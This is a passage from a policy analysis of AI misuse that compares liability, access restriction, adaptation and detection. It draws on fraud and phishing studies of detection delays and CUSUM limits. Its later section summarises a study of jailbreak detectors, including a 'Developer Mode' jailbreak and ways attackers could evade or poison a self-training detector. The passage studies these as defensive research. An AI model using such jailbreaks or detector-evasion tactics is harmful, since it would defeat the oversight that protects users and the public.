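| Arrangement | Low-risk company spends | High-risk company spends | Average cost of vetting plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $0 | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| One rule for everyone | $4,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 |
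| Liability, each company owns $25,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $7,400 |
| Liability, each company owns $4,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $13,250 |
| Liability, ample assets, but victims sue only once in 25 times | $0 | $400 | $18,200 |

If victims always sue, liability does better than the single rule when each company owns more than about $11,000. Below that, the single rule does better, even though it fits none of the companies.

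Shavell finds that it is often best to set a modest standard for everyone and use liability to push the riskier parties beyond it. If the threat of having to pay is weak enough, though, liability adds nothing and only rules should be used. The threat is plainly that weak for the rental scammers, but probably not for a large AI provider, except in the case of catastrophes. The theory therefore supports requiring a minimum set of safeguards from providers, with liability on top. It doesn't support restricting everything that an anonymous person might misuse, because rules have to be administered all the time, whereas the costs of liability arise only after harm. An identity check to stop one scammer would also inconvenience thousands of honest landlords.

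### The value of waiting

Another argument for acting early concerns irreversible steps. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions such as whether to build on a piece of wild land. Building destroys the wild land permanently, while waiting lets the owner learn more about what it is worth and still choose either option. A calculation that ignores the value of keeping both options open will favour building too soon.

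Deciding when to publish a model's weights has the same structure. Suppose a developer can publish now or in six months, and publishing now would bring society $10 million of benefit during those six months. After six months, everyone will know whether attackers can do much with the model. There is an 80% chance that they can't, in which case the model's use after that is worth $50 million, and a 20% chance that they can, in which case it does $150 million more harm than good.

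| Choice | First six months | Expected value afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $10 million | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = $10 million | $20 million |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 0 | 0.8 × 50 = $40 million | $40 million |

A developer who compared only the first two rows would publish now and lose half of the available value.

The information that arrives during the wait is worth $30 million, because it lets the developer avoid a 20% chance of losing $150 million. Getting it costs the $10 million of forgone benefit, so the net gain is $20 million. Economists have attached the name "option value" (or "quasi-option value") to both figures. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, uses it for the value of the information. If B is the value of having the model out in the second period, that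 value is

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. Here it is 40 − 10, or 30. It can never be negative, because someone who learns something new is always free to ignore it and carry on as planned. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, prefers the net gain, here $20 million.

If waiting meant losing $35 million in benefits instead of $10 million, the developer should publish immediately. At $10 million, waiting is better as long as the chance of a bad outcome is above about 7%. The result is more secure for all-or-nothing choices like this one than for choices of degree, such as how strict to make a filter.

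People seem to follow this reasoning at least roughly. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, gave subjects a series of investment decisions and found strong support for Henry's prediction that people commit themselves less now if they expect more information later. An AI company racing its competitors may choose differently.

The calculation assumes that the developer will learn something by waiting. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier uses the release of genetically modified organisms to examine the case where only the irreversible step produces new information, and shows that the reason to delay can then disappear. If the developer in the table above learned nothing in six months, it would be choosing between $20 million now and $10 million later, and should publish.

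OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment is essentially that AI is like Charlier's organisms, since theory and laboratory tests won't reveal how people will misuse a model. But testing before release reveals a good deal, including the universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A company can also learn from real users by offering the model over the internet while keeping the weights to itself, so that it can withdraw the model if the misuse turns out to be bad.

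Option value is therefore a much stronger argument against publishing weights than against ordinary commercial release. With a hosted model, the irreversible part is the harm people do before the company withdraws it. That might be a modest sum of money for the rental scam, but for a pathogen it might be all of the harm.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD notes that governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they also can't reverse the warming that occurs while they wait. A hospital that can't use a new model to find holes in its software may suffer a break-in that the model would have prevented. Even when economists can estimate option value, it may not settle whether to delay. The OECD describes one of the few studies that estimated it, which found that option value justified more conservation of forests in Costa Rica but mattered considerably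 less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

### Precaution for some harms

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) turns this reasoning into two limited policy principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it.

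He rejects the broader rule that nobody should take a step that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe, because almost every step might cause serious harm, including precautions. For example, if a developer releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, criminals may use it to break into hospitals. If the developer withholds the model, hospitals may keep flaws that criminals then find some other way. The rule would forbid both choices, and people who think it gives clear guidance are probably considering only one of the risks.

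Advice to pay for an option is more useful because an option has a price. In the earlier example, regulators should accept a six-month delay that costs $10 million and refuse one that costs $35 million. Withholding a model, limiting it to vetted users and requiring a developer to keep the weights private all buy an option, at different prices.

Catastrophes need separate treatment because people easily neglect them. A one-in-100,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills ten million people amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year. In almost every year nobody dies, so a regulator who judges by recent experience will spend nothing on prevention. Detect-then-block has the same weakness because it improves by learning from past cases. But Sunstein's principle doesn't determine how much extra to spend, and people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology. Applying it requires at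 least a plausible account of how someone would use the model's answer to cause the disaster.

"Irreversible" is also ambiguous. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time only runs forwards. A tenant who gets her deposit back after a scam has still lost a weekend to it. He distinguishes two narrower meanings. The first is the loss of flexibility, which the option calculation measures. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses flexibility even if nobody ever misuses them. The second is the loss of something unique, which no payment can replace. A death in an epidemic is such a loss, even if the model responsible was withdrawn the same day. Supporters of restriction need to say which meaning they intend, since hosting a model instead of publishing it protects only against the first.

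### Misuse that the provider never sees

A scammer who runs an open-weight model avoids both access restrictions and detection, because he needs nobody's permission to use it. Critics who start from this fact fault both strategies for trying to control the attacker's tools.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues (2024) propose adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. They argue that limits on who can build or use advanced AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also block beneficial uses. They see adaptation as a complement to such limits. It includes measures that make a harmful use less likely, defend the target when it happens, or repair the damage afterwards. In the rental scam, a housing site could check that advertisers control the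 flats they list, a bank could delay a first payment to an unfamiliar account, and an insurer could refund the deposit. None of them would need to know whether a model wrote the messages, or which one.

How much this matters depends on how much misuse the provider can see. Suppose ten tenants a day lose their deposits to rental scams, with half the scammers using a monitored model and half an open-weight one. The provider blocks the scams on its own model after twelve days. Over 60 days, scammers using the monitored model would take deposits from 5 × 12 = 60 tenants, and the others from 5 × 60 = 300. If the provider cut its exposure window to six days, it would spare 30 people. If banks instead stopped a fifth of the deposits by delaying suspicious payments, they would spare 72. With these invented numbers, the banks would do more good unless the provider could see at least 77% of the scams.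 But some honest tenants would lose flats while their payments were on hold.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a further reason for looking beyond the model in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the harmful part may be a link that the fraudster adds later. An email filter or web browser can check that link. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences against misuse to sit downstream of the model, where more context is available. They also consider restricting access to AI brittle, because one leaked or published model can defeat it. They favour resilience, meaning the ability to cope with harm, including harm that nobody foresaw. Their phishing example applies to a good deal of everyday misuse, but it is less persuasive for biological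 weapons, where a model's answer may itself contain the dangerous part and everybody is a target.

Defenders need time to prepare for a new AI capability. It usually appears first in an expensive model from one of a few companies, then becomes cheaper to reproduce until many people can have it. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. She thinks governments should assume that most capabilities will eventually spread widely, and use the buffer to strengthen whatever those capabilities threaten.

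In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind. These comparisons measure general ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Criminals may also take a while to adopt a model after its release. Defenders could still repair well-maintained software in a few months, but they couldn't build a vaccine factory in that time.

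The lag also limits what one company can achieve by withholding a model, because the restriction prevents misuse only until somebody else offers the same capability freely, unless defenders make good use of the time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, was an attempt to do so. Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. It gave access to companies and organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find the flaws first. The model had already discovered thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

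Glasswing combines the two approaches, since it restricts access in order to protect the targets. It also showed that repair is a bottleneck. When Anthropic announced the project, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. That figure came very early, and publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would have been reckless, but somebody still has to write, test and install each repair. If that takes longer than the open-weight lag, defenders will still have many known flaws to repair when attackers gain the means to find them.

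Evidence from actual attacks gives this view more support. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

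This supports the argument that much misuse happens where providers can't see it, although a provider could in principle detect resold access. It also suggests that defenders don't need to recognise a new kind of misuse if it exploits an old weakness. A hospital that installs updates promptly is harder to attack, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. But the centre could count only the attacks it knew about, and the most skilful ones are the most likely to be missing. Security agencies have also been recommending good practice for decades to organisations that lack the staff or money to follow it. Cheaper attacks make this problem worse, because a small charity that was once hardly worth a criminal's time may now be worth attacking for a few cents of computing.

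### What would settle the disagreement

The time providers take to recognise novel misuse matters to all three views. If they usually recognise it within days, they can repair their filters well before an equivalent open-weight model appears. If recognition takes several months, the open-weight model may arrive first, and even a perfect repair will protect only one company's service.

A short delay before detection is less reassuring if most of the loss comes early. Supporters of restriction expect large early losses in the cases they care about, while supporters of detection hope that attackers will reveal themselves in small trial runs before doing much damage. Both are claims about how people behave, so researchers can test them against records of past abuse.

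The three views also assume different things about what a banned user does next. Detection is most valuable if the user gives up or needs weeks to regain access. If he can return under another name, identity checks become more attractive. If he moves to an open-weight model, only protecting the target still works.

A provider can reasonably tolerate some losses from the first wave of misuse in exchange for open access if victims can recover what they lost, as with a refunded deposit. If they can't, fast repair helps only the next potential victim. Even then, restricting access is worthwhile only if the burden on legitimate users is proportionate, and that burden varies enormously with the kind of misuse. Limits on a few dangerous laboratory techniques would affect fairly few scientists, many of whom could prove who they are, whereas limits meant to stop the rental scam would affect landlords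 in general.

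## How long new kinds of misuse go unrecognised

Card companies can measure their detection lag fairly well because most people eventually notice charges they didn't make. AI providers rarely get that kind of help. They can read a whole conversation, which is an advantage over banks, which see little more than the amount, shop and time of a purchase. Even so, a provider would probably take longer to recognise a new scheme than the card figures suggest.

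### How a bank learns that a payment was fraudulent

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on the one the researchers' industrial partner uses. Automatic rules immediately refuse the most blatantly fraudulent payments. A statistical model then scores the payments that went through for fraud risk, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards. If a holder denies making a payment, the investigators block the card and label the payment as fraud. In the experiments, investigators could check 100 cards a day, while the larger of the two datasets contained about 180,000 payments a day.

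The bank has to wait for cardholders' disputes to label the remaining payments, and the paperwork adds further delay. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the bank assumes it was genuine. Fraud that nobody noticed is therefore labelled as genuine in the training data.

Delays in fraud monitoring vary by business. Drawing on their work at the travel site Booking.com, Tax, de Vries and colleagues estimated in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) that investigations take minutes to days and fraud reports from outside take days to weeks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge how well a fraud model has done.

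The investigators' labels arrive quickly, but they are least useful for new kinds of fraud because they cover only payments that the model has already flagged. If fraudsters invent a trick that the model scores as safe, the investigators never phone the customers, and the bank has to wait for those customers to dispute the payments.

Checking some payments at random would help, but most of those checks would find nothing. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied the trade-off between catching current frauds and learning to detect future ones. About 0.2% of payments in their data were fraudulent. At that rate, investigators who checked 100 random payments a day would find any fraud on only about 18% of days, and Carcillo and colleagues conclude that this would be impractical for any real system.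 An AI provider can look for new kinds of misuse with less effort by using a tool such as Clio. But the tool can analyse only what is in the conversation, whereas a fraud investigator can ask the cardholder whether the payment was theirs.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found a way to use both sources of labels. They trained one model on the investigators' recent labels and another on the older, nearly complete ones, then averaged the two estimates of the chance of fraud:

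P(fraud) = ½ × P(fraud, from recent labels) + ½ × P(fraud, from older labels)

Pooling all the labels in a single model worked less well, because the few recent labels had too little influence among the millions of old ones.

To test how well the combined system coped with sudden change, the researchers joined pairs of non-consecutive months into ten short streams, so that behaviour shifted abruptly in the middle of each. They measured what share of the 100 cards chosen for checking had been defrauded. After the shift, that share fell by 12.5% for a model trained only on labels at least a week old, and by 7.7% for the combined system, which also used fresh labels. The fresh labels therefore prevented a little over a third of the drop, even though they came from a tiny and unrepresentative set of payments.

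Blocking also leaves gaps in the labels. Tax and colleagues point out that once a company refuses a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Some companies therefore let through a small random share of the payments they would otherwise block, and accept the resulting fraud in order to get accurate data. An AI provider could do the same with suspected spam, but could hardly do so with requests about pathogens.

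### How long a defrauded card stays usable

The payments company Worldline has measured the delay directly. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company blocked only about 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within seven to ten days.

Part of the reason is that the automatic check has about a tenth of a second to decide and has to avoid embarrassing honest customers at the till, so it lets doubtful payments through for slower analysis. Alerts from that analysis then wait from a few minutes to several days for an investigator, depending on how risky they look.

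More than 90% of defrauded cards had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had three or more. Since 70% of the cards were also still unblocked after a day, at least 40% must have been both unblocked and used at least three more times. The owners made some of these transactions, but many followed almost immediately, which fits the investigators' impression that thieves use a card as fast as they can before somebody blocks it.

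Nguyen and colleagues made use of the delay by building a model that uses the transactions after a suspicious payment as well as those before it. For example, a purchase abroad is less suspicious if the next few purchases are in the same town, and more suspicious if the customer is back home an hour later. On more than 30 million transactions, this model did better than a similar one that used only earlier transactions. Offline monitoring of AI conversations has the same advantage over a real-time classifier.

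The exposure window for a single card is seven to ten days, and most of those cards were presumably compromised by familiar kinds of fraud. Recognising a new method takes longer, because a bank can block fifty cards one by one without realising that all fifty owners had shopped at the same hacked website. Detection also takes longer when the victim has no statement to check. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, for instance, puts the median duration of workplace fraud at 12 months.

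For the rental scam, then, the nine days assumed earlier would be a good result. The provider would have recognised a new scheme, without help from the victims, about as fast as Worldline blocks a stolen card.

### Changes that mean nothing, and changes that leave no trace

A bank that can't wait for labels can watch for unusual changes in the payments themselves, but honest customers also change their habits all the time. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, measured such changes in Belgian shop payments from March to May 2015. For every pair of the 92 days, they trained a classifier to predict which of the two days a payment came from. If its predictions were accurate, spending on those days must have differed.

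The days fell into four groups: ordinary working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays; and school holidays. When the researchers added the type of day to a fraud detector's inputs, its score on a standard measure of accuracy for rare events rose only from 0.199 to 0.204. The most visible changes in the data were about shopping, and knowing about them hardly helped to find fraud.

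An alarm that responded to every change would therefore go off each weekend. Tax and colleagues describe a similar problem at online shops, where a redesigned payment page makes thousands of honest customers look abnormal overnight. AI providers presumably have the same problem whenever they release a model or the school term begins.

Fraud can also change without changing how payments look to the bank. Without labels showing which payments were fraudulent, the bank can detect a change in the mix of payments it receives. But if the mix stays the same, it can't detect a change in the chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent. For example, if thieves learn to buy the same groceries as the cards' owners, at the same hours and for the same amounts, the records look normal until the owners complain.

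Solozobov tested both situations on a public dataset of about 590,000 online transactions, adding artificial changes and withholding the labels for 30 to 180 days. The label-free monitors caught every change that altered the inputs and missed the one that did not. The second result follows from the definitions, so it would hold for any label-free monitor. The same limit applies to the rental scam unless the provider starts measuring something new, such as how many cities one landlord seems to own flats in.

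Better algorithms recover only part of the performance lost when labels arrive late. Parreira and Prati (2026) tested seven lengths of delay on eleven datasets and found that performance fell as the delay grew, according to a summary in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026). A method that Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) designed for late labels improved accuracy by 0.59% to 2.29%, depending on the underlying model. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) reports that most methods for adapting to drift still assume that labels arrive immediately, and describes the combined effect of delay and drift as an open problem.

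Prati and de Faria propose that, until a payment's label arrives, the bank should count it using the model's own estimate, so a payment with a 30% chance of being fraudulent counts as 0.3 of a fraud. The bank corrects the entry when the label arrives. On real data, this sometimes gave a good running estimate of the share of fraud the model was catching, but it only partly corrected the estimate of how many alerts were right. The method's accuracy depends on how well the model's probabilities match reality, and they probably match badly for a new kind of fraud. If the model gives each of a thousand fraudulent payments a 1% chance of being fraud, the bank will at first count them as ten frauds.

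### The fastest any detector could be

Suppose a provider's classifier normally flags 1% of conversations and a new scheme raises that to 2%. Even with a perfect record of the flags, the provider needs time to distinguish a real rise from random variation. Statisticians can calculate how long with CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), a method E. S. Page published in 1954.

CUSUM keeps a running score. Flags are twice as likely after the change as before it, so each flagged conversation adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the score, and each unflagged one subtracts about 0.010. The score can't fall below zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a chosen threshold. While the true flag rate is 1%, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the score stays near zero. Once the rate is 2%, the score climbs by an average of 0.0039 per conversation.

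That average climb is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish one probability distribution from another. If the flag rate is p₀ before the change and p₁ after it, the divergence is

D = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach. Let γ be the average number of conversations between false alarms. A threshold of ln γ is roughly enough to achieve it, so the expected delay is about

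ln γ / D

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no other method can do much better than this in the worst case.

If γ is one million, ln γ is 13.8, and the provider needs about 3,500 conversations to notice a rise from 1% to 2%. For a rise from 1% to 1.1%, D is only 0.000049, and the provider needs about 280,000 conversations. The second rise is one-tenth the size but takes about 80 times as many conversations to detect, because D shrinks roughly with the square of the change.

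The simple formula exaggerates the delay when the change is small. A closer approximation finds the threshold h that satisfies

γ = (e^h − h − 1) / D

and then puts the delay at

(h − 1 + e^(−h)) / D

This gives about 1,900 conversations for the larger rise and 61,000 for the smaller, so the smaller one still takes more than 30 times as long.

Even for a big provider, which handles 61,000 conversations quickly, the statistical limit matters when misuse is rare compared with everything else on the service. The table uses the closer approximation for a provider that has a million conversations a day, normally flags 1% of them, and accepts one false alarm a year.

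| Extra flagged conversations a day | Average delay before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 hours |
| 100 | 8 days |
| 20 | 73 days |

A group as small as the rental scammers would be near the bottom of the table and could defraud people for more than two months before the total looked unusual. Even after the alarm, investigators would have to find 20 new cases among about 10,020 flagged conversations a day.

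The provider can do far better by counting a narrower category of conversations. Suppose a clustering tool picks out conversations that produce advertisements repeating one deposit message across several cities, and that ten a day are normal. Twenty more a day would triple the count, and CUSUM would raise an alarm in about half a day. The provider could also track 10,000 such categories at once. To keep the total at one false alarm a year, it would have to make γ 10,000 times larger for each category, but the delay would rise only to a little over a day, because it grows with the logarithm of γ.

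This is a strong argument for tools like Clio, provided that their categories separate misuse from similar honest use. If the tool puts the scam in a general category of advertisements for flats, which has 5,000 honest conversations a day, the delay is about seven weeks. A provider that knew to separate listings by their deposit messages would already have partly recognised the scam.

All these delay estimates assume that conversations are independent and that the normal rate is steady, but real abuse comes in bursts. Prati and de Faria examined a well-known set of card payments in which about one in 580 was fraudulent. If the frauds had been scattered at random, about 18% of stretches of 1,000 payments would have contained none, but 38% contained none. A detector tuned for random scatter would mistake many ordinary bursts for something new, so its owner would have to raise the threshold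 and wait longer to detect new misuse.

The calculation also assumes that the new misuse triggers some flags. If it triggers none, p₁ equals p₀, D is zero, and the alarm will never respond to the misuse.

### A detector tested on ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is the closest AI equivalent to the card studies. It measures how a detector's accuracy changed from February to December 2023, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated across those months. All the jailbreaks were universal, meaning they could be reused with different harmful requests, and each worked in a single message. A typical one told ChatGPT to act as if it were in a "Developer Mode" that had to answer everything, and left a space for the harmful request.

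The researchers fine-tuned a small language model to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data, then left it unchanged for the remaining nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, which is still low but more than 25 times the initial rate.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week. Having people label all the new messages would be too expensive, so they trained each version on the previous version's guesses. Averaged over the whole period, the detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks without retraining and 0.3% with it, both at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining on the correct labels did no better.

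This helps providers a great deal because it eliminates label delay for this kind of misuse. It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's new jailbreaks were similar enough to the previous week's that the detector caught most of them, and it could then learn what was new about them before the next batch arrived.

When the detector misses a new attack, it labels the attack harmless and trains on the mistake, much as a bank does when nobody disputes a fraud. In the experiments, a detector that started with only one week of human-labelled data and retrained weekly on its own labels caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for retraining on correct labels. When it retrained monthly on its own labels, it caught 95.6%, practically the same as with no retraining.

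Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate method, which they call active monitoring, for attacks unlike anything in the training data. It ignores the wording of a jailbreak and tests what the jailbreak does:

1. A moderation tool picks out conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request it carried.
3. The system attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, each of a different type, and sends them to a test model.
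4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak.

Active monitoring was the weaker method on the main dataset. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. Active monitoring did better on GCG and AutoDAN, two families of attack that the detector had not been trained on. In both, a program searches for text that defeats the model's training. Among the attacks that worked, active monitoring caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts. The self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

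These last figures are the most relevant to novel misuse. A detector that was almost perfect on gradual change missed about nine in ten attacks of a really new kind. Active monitoring found most of them, but only after the model had given a harmful answer. Its false positive rate is also high enough that Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts. It works only when the answer is recognisably harmful by itself, so its first step would not flag a description of a two-bedroom flat, however the description was used.

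The study by Piet and colleagues probably makes detection look easier than it is, partly because it assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't adjust their jailbreaks to evade it. Tax and colleagues describe fraudsters modifying an attack until it succeeds, using the successful version more and more, and occasionally retrying old tricks to see whether the defences have lapsed. An attacker might even lead a self-training detector to learn that his jailbreak is harmless, by sending many versions that it already accepts.

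The attacks are also old, and a jailbreak copied from a 2023 website would be a poor test of the best-defended models of 2026. The people who still get past those models are more skilled than the hobbyists of 2023 and may change their methods less gradually.

Finally, much of the timing is simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated samples of 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. The researchers drew ten a day, favouring prompts that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and counted each prompt as new on the day its votes peaked. This is a reasonable model of what most users were trying at the time, but it leaves out the days or weeks when only a few people knew about the jailbreak, which are also part of the detection lag.

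## How much of the loss comes before the block: evidence from fraud

When a provider takes ten weeks to notice a scheme, nearly all of the harm may already have happened, or very little of it, depending on when the victims were hit. Finding out requires an hour-by-hour count of victims, which hardly anyone can make for AI misuse. Researchers have made such counts for phishing, in which criminals copy a bank's or shop's website and trick people into typing in their passwords.

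### A phishing attack, hour by hour

Normally only the criminal running a phishing page can see who visits it. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured these visits using the logs of a large payments company. Many phishing pages load the company's real logo from its servers, or send victims on to its real site afterwards, and the company's logs record these requests. The study matched a year of logs, from October 2018 to September 2019, with lists of known phishing addresses. It counted 4.8 million visits from browsers that the company recognised as its customers', and checked which of those customers later had fraud on their accounts.

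The average attack went like this:

| Time relative to detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 hours 42 minutes before | Somebody, probably the attacker, tests the page |
| 8 hours 44 minutes before | The first victim visits |
| 0 | The address appears on a list of phishing pages |
| 2 hours after | Browser warnings have cut the attack's success to 44% of its earlier level |
| 7 hours after | The warnings reach roughly their full effect, cutting success to 10% or less |
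| 12 hours 26 minutes after | The last victim visits |

The detection lag was therefore nearly nine hours and the response lag about seven. A little over 62% of victims' visits came before detection, so even if every browser had shown a warning at that moment, it would have come too late for most visits.

A visit to a fake page isn't itself a loss. At least 7.42% of the customers who visited one later had a fraudulent transaction on their account, on average 5.19 days after the visit. The quickest thieves took less than an hour, but in most cases the company had some time between the theft of the password and the theft of the money. It used that time to secure tens of thousands of accounts. The 62% therefore overstates the loss that a well-placed defender can't prevent. An AI provider is seldom so well placed, because it can't tell which tenants received the rental scammers' messages.

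Reports from the public would not have raised the alarm any faster. On average, the first report from a recipient came 9.62 hours after the phishing emails started arriving.

All these figures come from attacks on one company's customers, and Oest and colleagues could see only about 39% of the known phishing sites that imitated it. They could not see sites whose operators copied the logo onto their own server and never sent victims to the real site.

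### Most victims met an unusual attack

The average attack is a poor guide to what happened to the average victim. When Oest and colleagues grouped the fake pages by web domain, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89.13% of victims' visits, and the largest 5% for 77.79%.

Suppose there are 100 attacks. Ninety are small, last nine hours and catch 12 people each. The other ten last nine days and catch 885 people each, or about 89% of all victims. The average attack lasts 30 hours, but the average victim is caught by one that lasts about eight days.

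A defender who watches only the average attack length can easily choose the less useful improvement. If each attack catches people at a steady rate, halving the length of the small attacks lowers the average by about four hours and spares 540 people. Shortening the large attacks by a fifth lowers the average by about as much but spares 1,770. An AI provider that reported only its average time to a ban would have the same problem, because a thousand quick bans of spammers could keep the average low even if one fraud ring ran for months.

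The real attacks differed even more than those in the example. The largest campaign ran for 259 days and drew 145,306 visits, about 560 a day. Another drew 49,627 visits in a single day. Stopping each after 24 hours would have prevented more than 99% of the visits to the first and none to the second.

Oest and colleagues list the length and number of visits for each of the 20 largest campaigns, which together drew about 1.14 million visits. If visits came at an even pace within each campaign, these are the shares that an effective block would have been too late to prevent:

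| Time from first victim to block | Share of visits already made |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% |
| 2 days | 24% |
| 7 days | 50% |

The true shares are probably higher, because phishers send their emails in large bursts. Still, a defender who could reliably shut down the biggest campaigns within a day or two would have prevented much of the harm. The evidence therefore supports detect-then-block more strongly than the 62% figure alone does.

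Security companies detected pages belonging to these campaigns many times, and the largest had 41 reported addresses, but the detections did not block them effectively. By the time one address reached the browsers' blocklists, the criminals had moved the page to another address on the same domain. Many also used cloaking, which shows a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security scanner. Some created a separate address for each victim, so an investigator who followed a reported link found nothing there.

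That is how individual attacks could average 21 hours from first to last victim while campaigns averaged 13.55 days. The 21 hours corresponds to the time before a provider bans one of the rental scammers' accounts. The 13.55 days corresponds to the time before it stops the scam, and most of the harm depends on this longer period.

A more recent study, *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), found the same mixture of short and long attacks across many more brands. It took 286,237 phishing addresses from an industry list over five months and checked every half hour whether each site still worked. Half were gone within 5.46 hours of being listed, but the average was 54 hours because a minority lasted for days or weeks. These times are measured from detection, so they leave out however long each site had already been running.

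Lee and colleagues also checked the sites against Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Google listed only 18.4% of them, after an average of 4.5 days, and about 84% of those listings came after the site had gone. This looks much worse than the earlier finding that browser warnings nearly stopped an attack within seven hours. Phishers may have become better at avoiding the list. But much of the difference could also arise because a few sites attract most of the victims. If Google lists those sites, it can protect most people while missing most sites. Lee and colleagues counted sites, not victims, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

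Sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times lasted a median of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for sites that changed once. This is weaker evidence than it looks for the paper's conclusion that changing a site's appearance helps it survive. Sites were checked once every half hour, so a site had to survive for about two days before anyone could record 100 changes.

### Fraud that lasts for months

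Banks monitor for phishing fraud, but an employee who steals from an employer is often the person who keeps the records. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) collects 2,402 cases of fraud by employees from 143 countries and territories. The median time to detection was 12 months, and the median loss was $104,000. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method.

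Longer frauds cost more. The last column below shows the median loss divided by the midpoint of each duration range, a rough measure of how fast the money was lost.

| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss | Approximate loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 | $13,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | $11,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | $10,000 |
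| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | $8,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | $8,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | $10,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | $15,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | n/a |

The monthly loss stays within a fairly narrow range, so a constant rate times the length of the window describes the total loss much better than exponential growth does. This is plausible for a crime whose scale depends on what one person can take without being noticed. It is less reassuring about AI misuse, where a successful method can spread to strangers.

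ACFE treats each undetected month as costing the employer another $9,400. But its cases are different frauds that ended at different times, and nobody knows what the short ones would have cost had they continued. Large schemes may also be different kinds of fraud from small ones. Frauds by one person and frauds by three or more people both lasted a median of 12 months, so slower detection can't be why the median loss was $55,000 for one person and $324,000 for a group.

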